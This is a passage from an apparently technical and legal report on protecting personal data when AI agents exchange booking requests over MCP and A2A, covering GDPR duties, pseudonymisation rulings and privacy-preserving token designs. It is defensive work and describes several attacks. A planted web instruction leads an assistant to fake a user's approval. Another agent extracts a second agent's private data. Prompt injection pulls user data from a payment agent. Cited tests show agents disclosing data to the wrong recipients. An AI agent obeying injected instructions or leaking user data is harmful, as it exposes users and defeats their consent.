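A2A does little to make up for this loss of control. Agents find each other through Agent Cards, public descriptions of what an agent can do. According to Data Protection Report, the cards have no fields for how a company will use, share or store personal data, and nothing stops a company from publishing false claims. An agent may also choose its partners while running, so A's lawyers could approve the software before anyone knows which companies will receive the patient's data.

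A company keeps control of a user's calendar when its assistant shares the data with another of the company's own agents, but loses that control when the assistant sends it to another company's agent, whether over MCP or A2A. Sending fewer details would therefore protect the user much more than switching protocols.

The boundary also completes a chain of threats that Elshout found only by studying both protocols together. The bank's agent assembles a profile of a customer through MCP and sends a version without her name to the card network over A2A. This version still describes how often she pays, where, and whether she uses her normal device. The card network holds transactions from many banks and may recognize her by comparing them with the profile. Whether the profile identifies her therefore depends on what data the card network already has, which the bank can't check.

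The same could happen with the patient's request. A gathers her treatment dates and sends B a request without her name or customer number. If only one of B's past customers has booked a step-free room near the clinic every three weeks, B can still work out who she is.

Elshout did not test re-identification on real data and assumes that the profile is detailed enough to single someone out. Elshout calls re-identification the weakest of the eight claims about the protocols because the same matching would work over any channel. Five experts nevertheless confirmed the threat, and one pointed out that Mastercard can already match card numbers to people. Dangol (2026) points out in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* that even if the messages were encrypted, outsiders could still see which agents contact each other and when.

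### What can happen to the user

Elshout's study describes how harm could arise but documents no actual cases. The best-supported harm is profiling across tasks, because the specifications allow companies to keep and reuse what they receive. The possibility that agents could infer a customer's household, spending habits or health and add these inferences to a company's databases came up in a consultation on the method with one of LINDDUN's developers. If the patient's assistant later asked B for travel insurance, B might already suspect that she had cancer. This example is an inference, but it requires only ordinary record keeping.

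Differential pricing is more speculative. A hotel that sees the $600 limit has a reason to charge more, even without the patient's name. But the fraud case involves no seller, and Elshout presents no evidence on prices. Showing that this happens would require comparing quotes for requests that are identical except for the limit.

The risk of later compelled disclosure has a firmer basis. One expert noted that Mastercard and Visa are American companies, so a US government order could force them to hand over data they received from European banks. Elshout cites the CLOUD Act, under which such an order can apply regardless of where the company stores the data or what it has promised in its contracts. Elshout gives no example of a government using this power to obtain records of agents' exchanges. The patient faces a similar kind of risk, but only if a company received and kept a record of her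 request that it could be forced to produce.

Mistakes can also harm a user who doesn't know that anyone has processed her data. In Elshout's case, a false match on a sanctions list could lead to a refused payment or a suspended account, and the customer couldn't find the error through the system. Five experts disputed the priority of the two threats about the customer's lack of knowledge and control, mostly because customers accept fraud checks in their account terms. That argument is much weaker for the patient's trip. A bank may have good reason not to alert a suspected fraudster, but A could show the patient its message to B before sending it.

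## What data protection law requires when agents share user data

In Europe, the law limits what A may send B, even if the protocol allows more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies based in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. It applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, and it applies whether a person or a program shares that data.

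Regulators have only begun to apply data protection law to agents. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide from Spain's data protection authority, covers organizations that deploy agents but not private use at home. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on its early thinking in January 2026, but the report is expressly not formal guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, adopted guidelines in July on anonymization, web scraping and blockchain, according to IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator. None of these guidelines is about agents. Most of what follows therefore comes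 from applying general rules to the patient's trip.

### Which company answers for what

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. The hotel is a controller because it decides what to keep about its guests. B is very likely one too, since it picks the hotels, charges its own fee and keeps its own customer file. In a nearly identical example, the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on the two roles treat a travel agency, an airline and a hotel chain that exchange customer data to make bookings as separate controllers. If the three companies built a shared booking platform and decided together how it should use the data, they would be joint controllers, and Article 26 would require them to agree on who informs customers and who answers their requests.

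The AEPD advises companies to ask what their relationship would be if people did the same work without agents. When a health facility's agent sends treatment costs to an insurer, both are controllers. An outside translation service that receives personal data is a processor. B would be a processor if it searched for rooms purely on A's instructions. Article 28 would then require a contract that holds B to those instructions and bars it from using another processor without A's permission.

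That arrangement would protect the patient better, because B could not keep her travel dates for its own marketing. But the contract has to exist before B handles the data, which is awkward for agents that choose their partners while running. The AEPD suggests a whitelist of approved services.

The patient has no duties under the GDPR, which exempts people who act for purely personal reasons. A is probably a controller, because it designed the assistant that decides what to read in her calendar and what to send. It must tell her who receives her data, or at least which kinds of company do. AEPD points out that this includes any recipients added through the use of agents. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the January report by the UK regulator, ICO, warns that companies may struggle to do this, because communication between agents that no human observes will make it harder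 to understand where information goes.

### Necessity, one operation at a time

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. The same article requires data minimization, which limits the data to what those purposes need, so a purpose as loose as "arranging travel" would allow far more data than the patient's booking requires.

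The ICO expects that some organizations will set their purposes too broadly, to cover everything an agent might do. Some of the people it consulted wanted users to decide in advance what an agent may see, while others preferred to give it wide access because context improves the results. The ICO itself says a company should not give an agent information merely because it might be useful later.

AEPD also applies minimization to each operation within a task. In its example of an agent that answers email, checking the grammar of a reply does not require the recipient's name. Sending the reply does require the name, but not an analysis of the text. The hotel booking can be divided in the same way, as follows.

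| Operation at the hotel | What the hotel agent needs | The patient's name |
|---|---|---|
| Quote a price | Dates, type of room, step-free access | Not needed |
| Check authority | Proof that a user approved the booking and that the price is within her limits | Not needed |
| Reserve the room | A guest name for the front desk | Needed |
| Take payment | A payment credential that works | Depends on the payment method |
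| Register the guest on arrival | Whatever local law prescribes | Needed where the law prescribes it |

Putting her name in the proof of authority exposes it more widely than the booking requires. B asks ten hotels for a price, and the nine that never host her don't need her name. The tenth will learn it anyway, but can keep it in the reservation system. If the name is inside a token, it can travel to every internal service and log that handles the request, as it does in Raut's draft for transaction tokens.

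Checking authority requires identity when the authority is over something that already belongs to a particular person. Before letting the patient's assistant spend her loyalty points or read her medical record, the company holding them has to know whose they are. Booking an empty room doesn't require identity in this way, because any customer may do it. Before changing a booking, the hotel must know that the request comes from whoever made it, but a secret reference or a cryptographic key can establish that without a name.

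### The case that better proofs make full identity excessive

Recital 39, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, allows the processing of personal data only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means". Suppose A can give C a proof, which C can verify, that some real customer approved a refundable room at C's price. C can then check authority without the patient's name, so sending the name for that purpose exceeds what is necessary, even if it was acceptable before the proof existed.

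Article 25, on data protection by design, strengthens the argument by requiring controllers to build minimization into their systems. It names pseudonymization as one suitable measure. The requirement applies both when a company designs the processing and while the processing is running, so A cannot choose a design in 2026 and ignore better ones in 2029. By default, A may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. These duties fall on companies that use a protocol, not on the people who write it, so A cannot excuse a message that shares unnecessary data by pointing out that A2A permits it.

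AEPD comes close to this argument with the example of an organization that needs to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The organization could download the list, which exposes everyone on it, or ask the organizer about only that employee. It could also use "zero-knowledge" strategies, which answer the question without exposing anybody. AEPD offers these as options to consider and does not say that the most private one is compulsory.

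Companies can reasonably point to cost, because Article 25 tells them to consider it along with the state of the art and the risks to people. Computing power is a minor part of that cost, because the signature checks described earlier take milliseconds. The larger expense is getting every hotel and travel agent to accept the same format, since a proof that C's software cannot read is not really another means of convincing C.

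An even better objection is that many of the designs are still drafts or prototypes. In the experiment by Donno and colleagues, one protective check accepted an altered grant. Article 32 requires appropriate security, so a company that replaced a well-tested login with untested cryptography could break one duty while trying to meet another. This objection weakens as standards settle and independent researchers test them.

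Recital 47 also recognizes fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but only for data "strictly necessary" to it. A hotel may want to spot a customer who reserves refundable rooms every week and cancels them all. It can recognize her by a stable number as well as by a name. If she causes serious damage, somebody must be able to find her, but A already can. Fraud prevention thus supports sending a persistent identifier and having a way to get the name in a dispute, but not sending the name with every request.

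On balance, the argument already counts against putting a name in a price request or a medical reason in a token, because A can leave both out with its existing technology. But it is not yet grounds for requiring a hotel to accept zero-knowledge proofs.

### A clinic's name as health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The GDPR's definition of health data includes information about health care services that reveals something about a person's health. The Court of Justice of the EU has read this definition broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though it is only probable that the customer will take them. A request that links the patient to treatment at a cancer clinic is a clearer case. A request for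 a room on the same street is less clear, but the same request every three weeks could suggest treatment.

This changes what A may send, because Article 9 has no general exception for carrying out a contract. The patient's booking justifies sharing her dates but not, by itself, her illness, so A would normally need her explicit consent to share that. The ICO doubts that companies deploying agents can easily obtain valid consent unless people have a genuine choice, for instance because the service also works without the sensitive data. The patient has that choice because B can search around a street address, which also means that B doesn't need the clinic's name.

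Her assistant should not simply agree on her behalf, either. AEPD warns that an agent might consent or enter a contract by mistake, under attack, or in exchange for access to a service. This could create a relationship between the user and a company she has never dealt with. AEPD wants controls on any automatic consent by an agent, and it suggests requiring an express action by the user before some data goes to third parties.

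C also has duties. If its software could infer that a guest has cancer and use that inference, the ICO expects C to have an Article 9 condition and tell people, or to put technical restrictions on the system. C may also receive a diagnosis it never asked for because B's agent included too much detail in a message. The EDPB has considered similar accidental collection in web scraping. GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping* explains that companies must take measures to prevent it and that no general exemption from Article 9 covers it. If regulators treat agents similarly, C should filter out such details before they reach its logs.

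Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, is stricter in one respect. A company may collect or share sensitive data only if strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, even if she consents. But the Act treats health data as sensitive only if the company uses it to identify her health status. A hotel that stored the clinic's name without using it might therefore escape the Maryland rule, whereas under the GDPR storage alone is processing.

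### When a customer number is personal data for the hotel

If A replaces the patient's name with customer number 8841, the number remains personal data for A because A can use it to look her up. Whether it is also personal data for C depends on the September 4, 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the collapse of Banco Popular in 2017, it invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers, which only the SRB could match to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The General Court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice of the EU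 set the annulment aside in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) and, according to eucrim, sent the case back to the General Court.

The SRB thus lost on the duty to inform, but the Court rejected the idea that coded data is personal "in all cases and for every person", as quoted in Burges Salmon's *Pseudonymised data CJEU provides clarification on the concept of personal data*. Coded data falls outside the definition only if the recipient genuinely cannot undo the coding, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains. A theoretical possibility of identification does not make the data personal. PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* quotes the Court as disregarding means of identification where the real risk is insignificant, for example because the law prohibits identifying the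 person. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation's definitions are identical to the GDPR's.

The Court judged the duty to inform from the SRB's point of view at the time the SRB collected the data. A must therefore tell the patient about recipients, even if they receive only a number they can't link to the patient.

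Whether 8841 is personal data for B and C depends on their roles. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026, assess data held by a processor from the controller's perspective. If B works on A's instructions, 8841 is therefore personal data in B's hands too, even if B cannot identify the user. If the recipient is independent, the guidelines assess the data from the recipient's own perspective. The EDPB's example is a research institute that receives records without identifying details from a hospital, decides for itself how to use them, and never returns them.

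C would struggle to show that it resembles the institute. The EDPB considers a person identifiable if someone can distinguish her from others in a way that makes different treatment possible. A hotel can do this without knowing her name if it recognizes 8841 and quotes her a higher price. The draft also tests whether someone can link a record to another dataset about the same person, a criterion that William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* calls "no linkage". A reused number, even a pairwise pseudonym, fails this test once the patient books under her own name. One-time tokens, which the AEPD recommends where agents must authenticate to outside services, would break the link.

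C may also have a legal way to learn her name. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about website visitors' IP addresses, the operator could ask the authorities to obtain a visitor's identity from the internet provider after a cyberattack. *ECJ paves the way for analysis and evaluation of pseudonymised data*, a commentary that finds the *SRB* ruling poorly explained on this point, treats such legal means as decisive if they take only reasonable effort. If A's terms entitled C to the patient's name whenever a guest damages a room, hotels would be more willing to accept bookings that look anonymous, but the clause could also make 8841 personal data for every hotel that can invoke it.

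C could promise not to identify anyone, but that may not be enough. According to Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?*, the EDPB draft would require stronger evidence from companies that rely on a legal ban on identifying people or a recipient's lack of interest in doing so. The consultation runs until October 30, 2026, so the details may change. For now, a hotel that receives a reusable number would be prudent to treat it as personal data. A hotel that receives a new number for each request has a much better case that the number is not personal data.

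Legislation looks unlikely to settle the matter soon. In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus reform package proposed adding an entity-by-entity test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the new wording would narrow the definition further than the Court had and encourage companies to look for loopholes, according to Addleshaw Goddard. They preferred to address the question through guidelines, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports. A Council draft from February 2026 dropped the change, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) found it still missing from the text of May 21. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading the European Parliament's work on the package, also opposed the change, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key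 lawmaker* (July 1, 2026).

### Duties to keep records and identify people

Companies often give legal reasons for collecting identities. Article 5 requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, which encourages them to keep evidence. The AEPD wants logs that trace where data came from, who changed it, and which outside service received it and why. It also recommends cryptographic identity checks for agents and multi-factor authentication for powerful accounts. The ICO says that dividing a task among many specialized agents can improve accuracy but make it harder to see what data the system uses and where it makes decisions.

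None of this requires the hotel to know the patient's name when it checks a spending limit. The identity checks in AEPD's guide apply to users, agents and components within a company's system, and A can authenticate the patient without passing the result to C. The guide also recommends logging only what is needed for traceability and security, using pseudonyms and setting expiry dates. When several tasks share a component, such as a language model, AEPD suggests that the component record the origin and type of each request but not its content. A could keep the list that connects 8841 to the patient, while B and C log only the number and the result of each check.

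Article 30 of the GDPR requires a register of processing activities that lists categories of people, data and recipients. It does not require a file on each person. Under Article 11, a controller whose purpose does not require identifying people need not collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. But if C cannot tell which records are the patient's, she may be unable to see or delete them unless she supplies her number, so A has to keep the number and show it to her.

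Payment law does require identification, but mostly by the patient's bank. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, the payer's provider must usually check two independent factors for an online payment, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the approval to the amount and the payee. Anti-money-laundering rules require the bank to verify who its customers are. Neither set of rules requires the bank to pass her identity documents to the hotel's agent.

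Under the Schengen Convention, hotels must have foreign guests complete a registration form and prove their identity, and some countries require the same of their own citizens. These rules apply when the patient arrives, so they don't justify identifying her to ten hotels that are only quoting a price. Tax law may require the hotel where she stays to keep her invoice for years, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not override such obligations. This exception covers the invoice but not a note about her clinic that B's agent attached to the request.

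## Intermediaries that vouch for a request without naming the user

The hotel needs the patient's name to reserve a room, but not to find out whether she approved the booking. Company A already knows who she is and what she allowed, so it can check the booking against her limits and send C a signed statement that the booking passed. A company that does this is a vouching intermediary. The signature covers only the statement, so C never has to read the grant with the line about the cancer clinic, but it has to trust A about what the grant permits.

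### What the hotel agent receives

The patient logs in to A and approves a refundable trip for at most $900. A's vouching service stores her approval along with the $600 restriction on B. B's travel agent then asks several hotels for offers, and C quotes $430 for a refundable room. B sends this offer to the vouching service, which confirms that the room is refundable, that $430 fits within what remains of both budgets, and that the patient hasn't withdrawn her approval. It then signs a statement like this one:

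```json
{
  "iss": "https://vouch.company-a.example",
  "aud": "https://hotel-agent.company-c.example",
  "iat": 1790813000,
  "exp": 1790813300,
  "jti": "f3b1c09e6d2a",
  "action": "room.book",
  "offer": "C-55172",
  "refundable": true,
  "limit": { "amount": "430.00", "currency": "USD" },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-company-b-key" }
}
```

Only C should accept the statement, because `aud` names C's hotel agent. The statement expires after five minutes, and C must refuse a second request with the same serial number (`jti`). The `cnf` claim provides key binding by holding a fingerprint of B's public key, and B must sign each request with the matching private key. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, such a signature covers details of the request, including its address and time, so a thief who copies the statement cannot use it.

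The statement has no `sub` claim. C learns that some customer of A approved this offer, but not who she is or why she is travelling. The limit equals the hotel's own quote, so C can't tell whether she would have paid $600. This works only because A signs after C names its price. If A signed in advance, the statement would have to include a maximum.

If B asks A to vouch for the $2,000 suite, the service refuses. If B obtains the statement for the $430 room and attaches it to a request for the suite, C sees that the offer and the amount don't match. A2A does not require short-lived tokens, according to Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*, so the companies have to enforce the five-minute expiry themselves.

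Checking such a statement takes little time. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) measured AttestMCP, an extension that adds certificates and message authentication to MCP. The median overhead was 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 with cached certificates, while a language model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond. The extension reduced the success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%. Authentication shows where a message came from, but an authentic message can still contain a planted instruction.

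For that reason, the vouching service should be ordinary software that compares prices and conditions, not a language model that judges whether B's offer seems reasonable. In joint tests by the Singapore and South Korean AI safety institutes, none of three agents handled every scenario correctly and safely (Singapore AISI, 2026). The agents often completed a task but read unnecessary data or disclosed information to the wrong recipient, even though nobody was attacking them.

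### Replacing the identifier at the company boundary

A large company that prefers to leave its internal systems alone can use a token service at its boundary to remove the patient's identity only when a request goes out. Inside A, every token contains her customer number, 8841. The service checks the internal token and issues an external one with a random value in place of the customer number. It also records which customer the value stands for, in case she later cancels or complains.

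OAuth Token Exchange provides the messages for such a swap, but the drafts by McGuinness and Raut that build on it keep the user's identifier. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that OAuth may be inadequate when a request crosses trust domains.

C therefore needs its own reason to accept A's signature, such as a contract or a list of approved issuers. It also needs a policy based on the issuer and the limit, because the random value matches no customer in its records.

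How often A changes the value determines what C can link. If A uses a new value for every request, C cannot tell from the token whether three price requests came from one customer or three. If A uses one value per trip, C can connect the quote, the booking and a later cancellation, which is useful and reveals little. If A used the same value everywhere and never changed it, it would work like a customer number and link all of that customer's requests.

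None of this helps if A's assistant writes the patient's name in the accompanying A2A message.

### A different pseudonym for each hotel

Some recipients have good reason to recognize a returning customer. OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's login standard built on OAuth, supports this with pairwise pseudonyms, which the company that manages the login calculates. The standard's example formula, which Dzhuvinov, in *Core 8.1*, quotes in a request for changes, is:

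sub = SHA-256(sector_identifier || local_account_id || salt)

The sector identifier usually comes from the recipient's web address, the local account ID is the provider's own number for the user, and the salt is a secret value. The two bars mean that the provider joins the strings end to end. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length value that nobody can feasibly reverse. For the patient, A would calculate:

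- at C: SHA-256("company-c.example" || "8841" || salt)
- at another hotel, D: SHA-256("company-d.example" || "8841" || salt)

C gets the same result every time, while D gets an unrelated value.

The salt must stay secret, because if C knew it, C could calculate the result for all 10,000 four-digit customer numbers and see which one matched. An early proposal in *Messages 2.1.1.1.1*, a discussion of the draft standard, would have required an identifier that only the provider could reverse.

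Dzhuvinov had seen developers copy the example formula literally and recommended HMAC, a standard way of combining a secret key with a hash. Connect2id's *Pairwise subject identifiers* describes another method. Connect2id's server encrypts the user's ID with a 256-bit secret key, in a mode that always gives the same output for the same input. The provider can then recover the ID by decrypting the pseudonym, without keeping a table, but anyone who steals the key can also decrypt it.

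Pairwise pseudonyms also don't protect a user from recipients that share a sector identifier, because those recipients all get the same pseudonym. Connect2id lets a company set this up by listing several of its web addresses in one file. This is convenient for a company with three websites, but a hotel group could use it to follow a guest across its brands. Curity's *Pairwise Subject Identifiers* warns that clients registered from a template could also end up with one sector identifier, and so with the same pseudonym for each user. Curity's server avoids this by using each client's unique ID instead.

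Pseudonyms are harder to use with delegation than with an ordinary login. If A calculates a pseudonym for B, and B forwards it to ten hotels, all ten receive the same value. A has to calculate a separate pseudonym for each hotel, so it must know which hotels B is contacting.

A pseudonym could replace the missing `sub` claim in A's statement, but it doesn't show what the patient approved, so C would still rely on the rest of the statement to check the booking. Pseudonyms are best suited to services where the patient wants to be recognized, such as a loyalty program, and poorly suited to price requests.

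### Tokens that their issuer cannot recognize

In all these designs, A can recognize its own statements, so if C gave A the serial number `f3b1c09e6d2a`, A could look up the patient. Blind signatures prevent this by letting a company sign a token without seeing it.

In the RSA version, slightly simplified, the signer has a public key (N, e) and a private key d. The patient's phone creates a token t with a random serial number and chooses another random number, r. The signature then takes four steps:

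1. The phone calculates b = H(t) · rᵉ mod N, where H is a hash function, and sends b to the signer.
2. The signer checks that she is a genuine customer and returns bᵈ mod N, which equals H(t)ᵈ · r mod N.
3. The phone divides by r, leaving the signature s = H(t)ᵈ mod N.
4. The hotel receives t and s and confirms that sᵉ mod N equals H(t).

The signer has seen only b. For any token the hotel later shows it, some value of r would connect that token to b, and the same is true of every other customer's request. The signer therefore cannot tell from its records which request produced the token.

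Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards, uses blind signatures, in which the signer can't see the message it signs, so that a website can accept a visitor as genuine without learning who she is. The website can send a challenge for the visitor's software to include in the message. The resulting token then works only at that website, but the signer doesn't learn which website it is.

This secrecy is a serious drawback for delegation, because a signer that can't read the token can't confirm that it says $430 and not $2,000. The signer can use a separate key for each kind of permission, such as "refundable room, up to $500", so that the key shows the limit. But narrower permissions make the user easier to identify. If the signer issues 400 tokens with the $500 key in a day, a hotel that receives one knows only that the guest is among 400 customers. If the signer had created a key for step-free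 rooms near the clinic at up to $430, the patient might be the only one to use it, and the blinding would no longer hide her.

Blinding also does nothing if A both blinds and signs the token, because A's assistant planned the trip and already knows about it. A separate company, perhaps the patient's bank, has to do the signing, and her phone or A has to do the blinding. The bank would then know that she obtained a token but not where she used it.

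Blind-signed tokens seem better suited to price requests than to bookings. To keep out scrapers, a hotel needs to know that a real customer is asking for a price, but it doesn't need to check a spending limit. It might also want to stop one customer from making thousands of requests. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a Privacy Pass protocol for anonymous rate-limited credentials, which is meant to cap how often a holder can use a credential without revealing who the holder is.

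### Running the check in attested hardware

With attested hardware, A's computers could check the booking without A's staff being able to read it. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the machine's operator cannot normally inspect. The processor also hashes the program's code and produces an attestation, which is a signed report containing the hash and the program's public key.

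The patient's phone checks the report, confirms that the hash matches the published vouching program, and encrypts her grant so that only this program can read it. B encrypts the hotel's offer the same way. The program compares the grant with the offer and signs the statement, and C checks both the statement and the report. C then knows which code approved the booking, whereas an ordinary statement would show only that A approved it.

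The user and the hotel still depend on the chip manufacturer, whose keys make the report credible. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine, and the company that runs a vouching service has physical access to its machines. Every software update also changes the hash, so someone has to examine the new version before C accepts it. The program can check only the grant it receives, so if A can invent a customer and submit a grant in her name, the program will approve the booking.

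*InterSAGE* includes a "Trusted Attestation Service", where "attestation" means that two agents prove their identities to each other, not that a processor reports what code it runs. The service passes challenges between the agents, caches the results of earlier checks and issues session tokens that expire. Each agent keeps its private key in its own protected component. A vouching service could use the same separation by having the patient's phone sign her grant. An intruder at A could then read the grant but not forge a new one.

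The table compares what each design reveals before the patient gives the hotel her name. It assumes that the request contains no identifying details.

| Design | The intermediary alone | The hotel agent alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement without a user identifier | The user, the hotel, the offer and the limit | That a customer of A approved this offer | The user's identity, through the serial number |
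| Boundary token service | The user, the recipient and the permission | A random value, new for each request or trip | The user's identity, through A's record of the values |
| Pairwise pseudonym | The user and every recipient she deals with | Which requests come from the same customer | Her identity and her whole history at this hotel |
| Blind-signed token | Who obtained a token, when, and for what kind of permission | That some customer holds that permission | No link through the token itself, but timing or a rare permission may identify her |
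| Attested hardware | When the service is in use and who connects to it | The approved offer and which program checked it | No more from the content if the hardware holds, but timing may match a user to a booking |

### A company that sees every booking

When A vouches for its own assistant's requests, no additional company learns about the trip. If one specialist company vouched for many assistants instead, it would see the patient's hotel near the clinic, her train, and whatever she books next month through a different assistant. The hotels would know less about her, but the specialist would hold a more complete record than any of them.

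Such a record would attract thieves and could be subject to the government orders discussed earlier. It would also give the specialist a commercial reason to share data with hotels. Blind signatures and attested hardware limit what these companies could combine. With the simpler designs, the user depends on contracts, audits and the prompt deletion of records. If every record were deleted, nobody could identify a guest who wrecks her room, so some systems leave the guest's identity with a party that may access it only in a dispute.

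A central service may also become a bottleneck. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that centralized management of agents' identities will not be viable at scale. It proposes tokens whose permissions each agent can narrow but not widen. The argument is about identifying agents, but it also applies to a service that must approve every booking while B and C wait. The user's own agent could instead present a signed credential, without calling an intermediary for each request.

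Another risk for C is that A might lie. A earns money when bookings go through, so it has some incentive to vouch for customers who don't exist or to overlook a limit. A hotel can protect itself with a contract that makes A pay for any booking the customer never approved. This is reasonable for a large assistant company and a hotel chain. A small, unknown assistant company would have more trouble persuading hotels to trust it, so vouching may favor companies that are already large.

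### When a vouched request is still root-anchored

C can no longer compare the booking with the patient's grant, because it never sees the grant. But a root-anchored ceiling doesn't require C to make the comparison personally. It requires that someone make it, and that no agent in the chain be able to change the outcome. A vouched request meets this standard under the following conditions:

- The service checks the booking against the approval that the patient gave, and not against B's description of it.
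- It applies every later restriction and subtracts what the agents have already spent. After B uses $150 of its $600 for transport and its fee, the service must refuse to vouch for a room above $450.
- The statement covers one action at one recipient, and C rejects it if B has changed anything or used it before.
- Only the service holds the signing key. In the experiment by Donno and colleagues, the hospital agent could raise a limit because it held the same secret key that protected the record.
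- A's assistant cannot write or alter the grant.

The last condition is easy to overlook because the assistant and the vouching service may belong to the same company. Suppose a planted instruction on a web page leads the assistant to tell the service that the patient has approved $2,000. If the service accepts this claim, it will issue an authentic but false statement, and C will in effect be applying a caller-anchored ceiling with A as the caller. To prevent this, the patient's approval has to reach the service through a screen that the language model does not control, or carry a signature from her phone.

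The designs differ in how well they can meet these conditions. A pairwise pseudonym on its own meets none of them, because it contains no limit. A blind-signed token for rooms up to $500 anchors the request only roughly, since C would accept a $490 booking even if the patient had only $450 left in the budget. Attested hardware gives C the best evidence, because C can confirm which program made the comparison. With an ordinary statement from A, the request may be fully root-anchored, but C can't verify that.

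### Sending personal details straight to the hotel

Vouching removes the patient's name from the proof of authority, but C still needs her name and a means of payment to complete the booking. If these details travel through A's assistant and B's travel agent, both can store or leak them. In *Improving Google A2A Protocol*, Louck and colleagues suggest letting the agents arrange the booking while the user sends sensitive data directly to the service that needs it.

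The direct channel is one of seven proposed changes to A2A. The others include short-lived tokens, narrower permissions and stronger customer authentication. Louck and colleagues also add a task state called `USER_CONSENT_REQUIRED`. In their vacation-booking example, the task pauses before a sensitive step and the user's app displays a request for consent. If she agrees, the task continues.

For the patient's trip, B could find the room and deliver A's statement to C. Her phone would then open an encrypted connection to C and send her name and card details with offer number C-55172. C could match these details to the approved booking, and neither A nor B would have to handle them.

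To show why agents shouldn't hold such data, Louck and colleagues built two agents in n8n, a tool for automating workflows. The first needed some private information for its work and had explicit instructions not to reveal it. The second had only to extract that information, and did so without advanced techniques. The researchers also cite a 2023 study in which 31 of 36 applications built on language models were vulnerable to prompt injection.

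The n8n demonstration shows that a leak can happen, but it used only one pair of agents, so it can't show how often leaks happen. It also didn't test the direct channel. Louck and colleagues report fewer leaks, with delays still low, but only for their extended protocol as a whole. The case for the direct channel therefore rests mostly on the fact that an agent can't reveal data it never had.

AP2's *Privacy and security* applies the same idea to the Agent Payments Protocol, which is designed to keep card details and other personal data with a specialized credentials provider and away from shopping agents. But Debi and Zhu (2026) built a working shopping agent on this protocol and used prompt injection to extract sensitive user data from it. Assigning separate roles therefore protects the data only if the software also keeps it out of the agent's reach.

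The direct channel adds the risk that the patient will connect to the wrong company. A2A supports signed Agent Cards but doesn't require them, and Semgrep warns that attackers can therefore impersonate agents easily. A fake hotel would receive her name and card details straight from her phone. *A2ABreak* (2026) criticizes Louck and colleagues' work for addressing privacy gaps in token lifetimes without examining A2A's broader structural vulnerabilities. Before the phone sends anything, it should check the hotel's certificate against the recipient named in A's statement, and A should have verified that recipient independently of B.

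Frequent consent requests could also become a formality. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* predicts that users will face thousands of authorization requests and approve them by reflex. One prompt before the patient's details go to a hotel she has chosen is manageable, but if every price request triggered a prompt, the prompts would soon lose their value. For now, developers would have to build the consent step themselves. Grith's *Google's A2A Protocol Has Zero Defenses Against Prompt Injection* notes that A2A has states for missing input and missing authorization but has not adopted the state for user consent.

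## Selective-disclosure credentials for delegated authority

A vouching intermediary has to sign a new statement for every booking, and the hotel has to trust the intermediary's reading of the patient's grant. With selective disclosure, the patient signs the grant once. Her agents can then show company C some of the grant's claims and withhold the rest without breaking the signature, so C can check her limits itself. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines the standard format, the Selective Disclosure JSON Web Token (SD-JWT). The IETF published the specification as RFC 9901 in November 2025.

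### How a hash stands in for a claim

An issuer creates the credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks whatever the holder chooses to show. Suppose the patient's bank issues a credential to her phone, and her family name is Möbius. The bank takes these steps, shown here with the values from Fett and colleagues' own example:

1. It picks a random salt and puts it in a list with the claim's name and value: `["_26bc4LT-ac6q2KI6cBW5es", "family_name", "Möbius"]`.
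2. It encodes the list as a string, called a disclosure: `WyJfMjZiYzRMVC1hYzZxMktJNmNCVzVlcyIsICJmYW1pbHlfbmFtZSIsICJNw7ZiaXVzIl0`.
3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of that string: `X9yH0Ajrdm1Oij4tWso9UzzKJvPoDxwmuEcO3XAdRC0`.
4. It puts the hash in the credential where the name would have been, does the same for the other claims, shuffles the hashes and signs the result.

In abridged form, the bank signs this:

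```json
{
  "iss": "https://bank.example",
  "exp": 1798761600,
  "_sd_alg": "sha-256",
  "_sd": [
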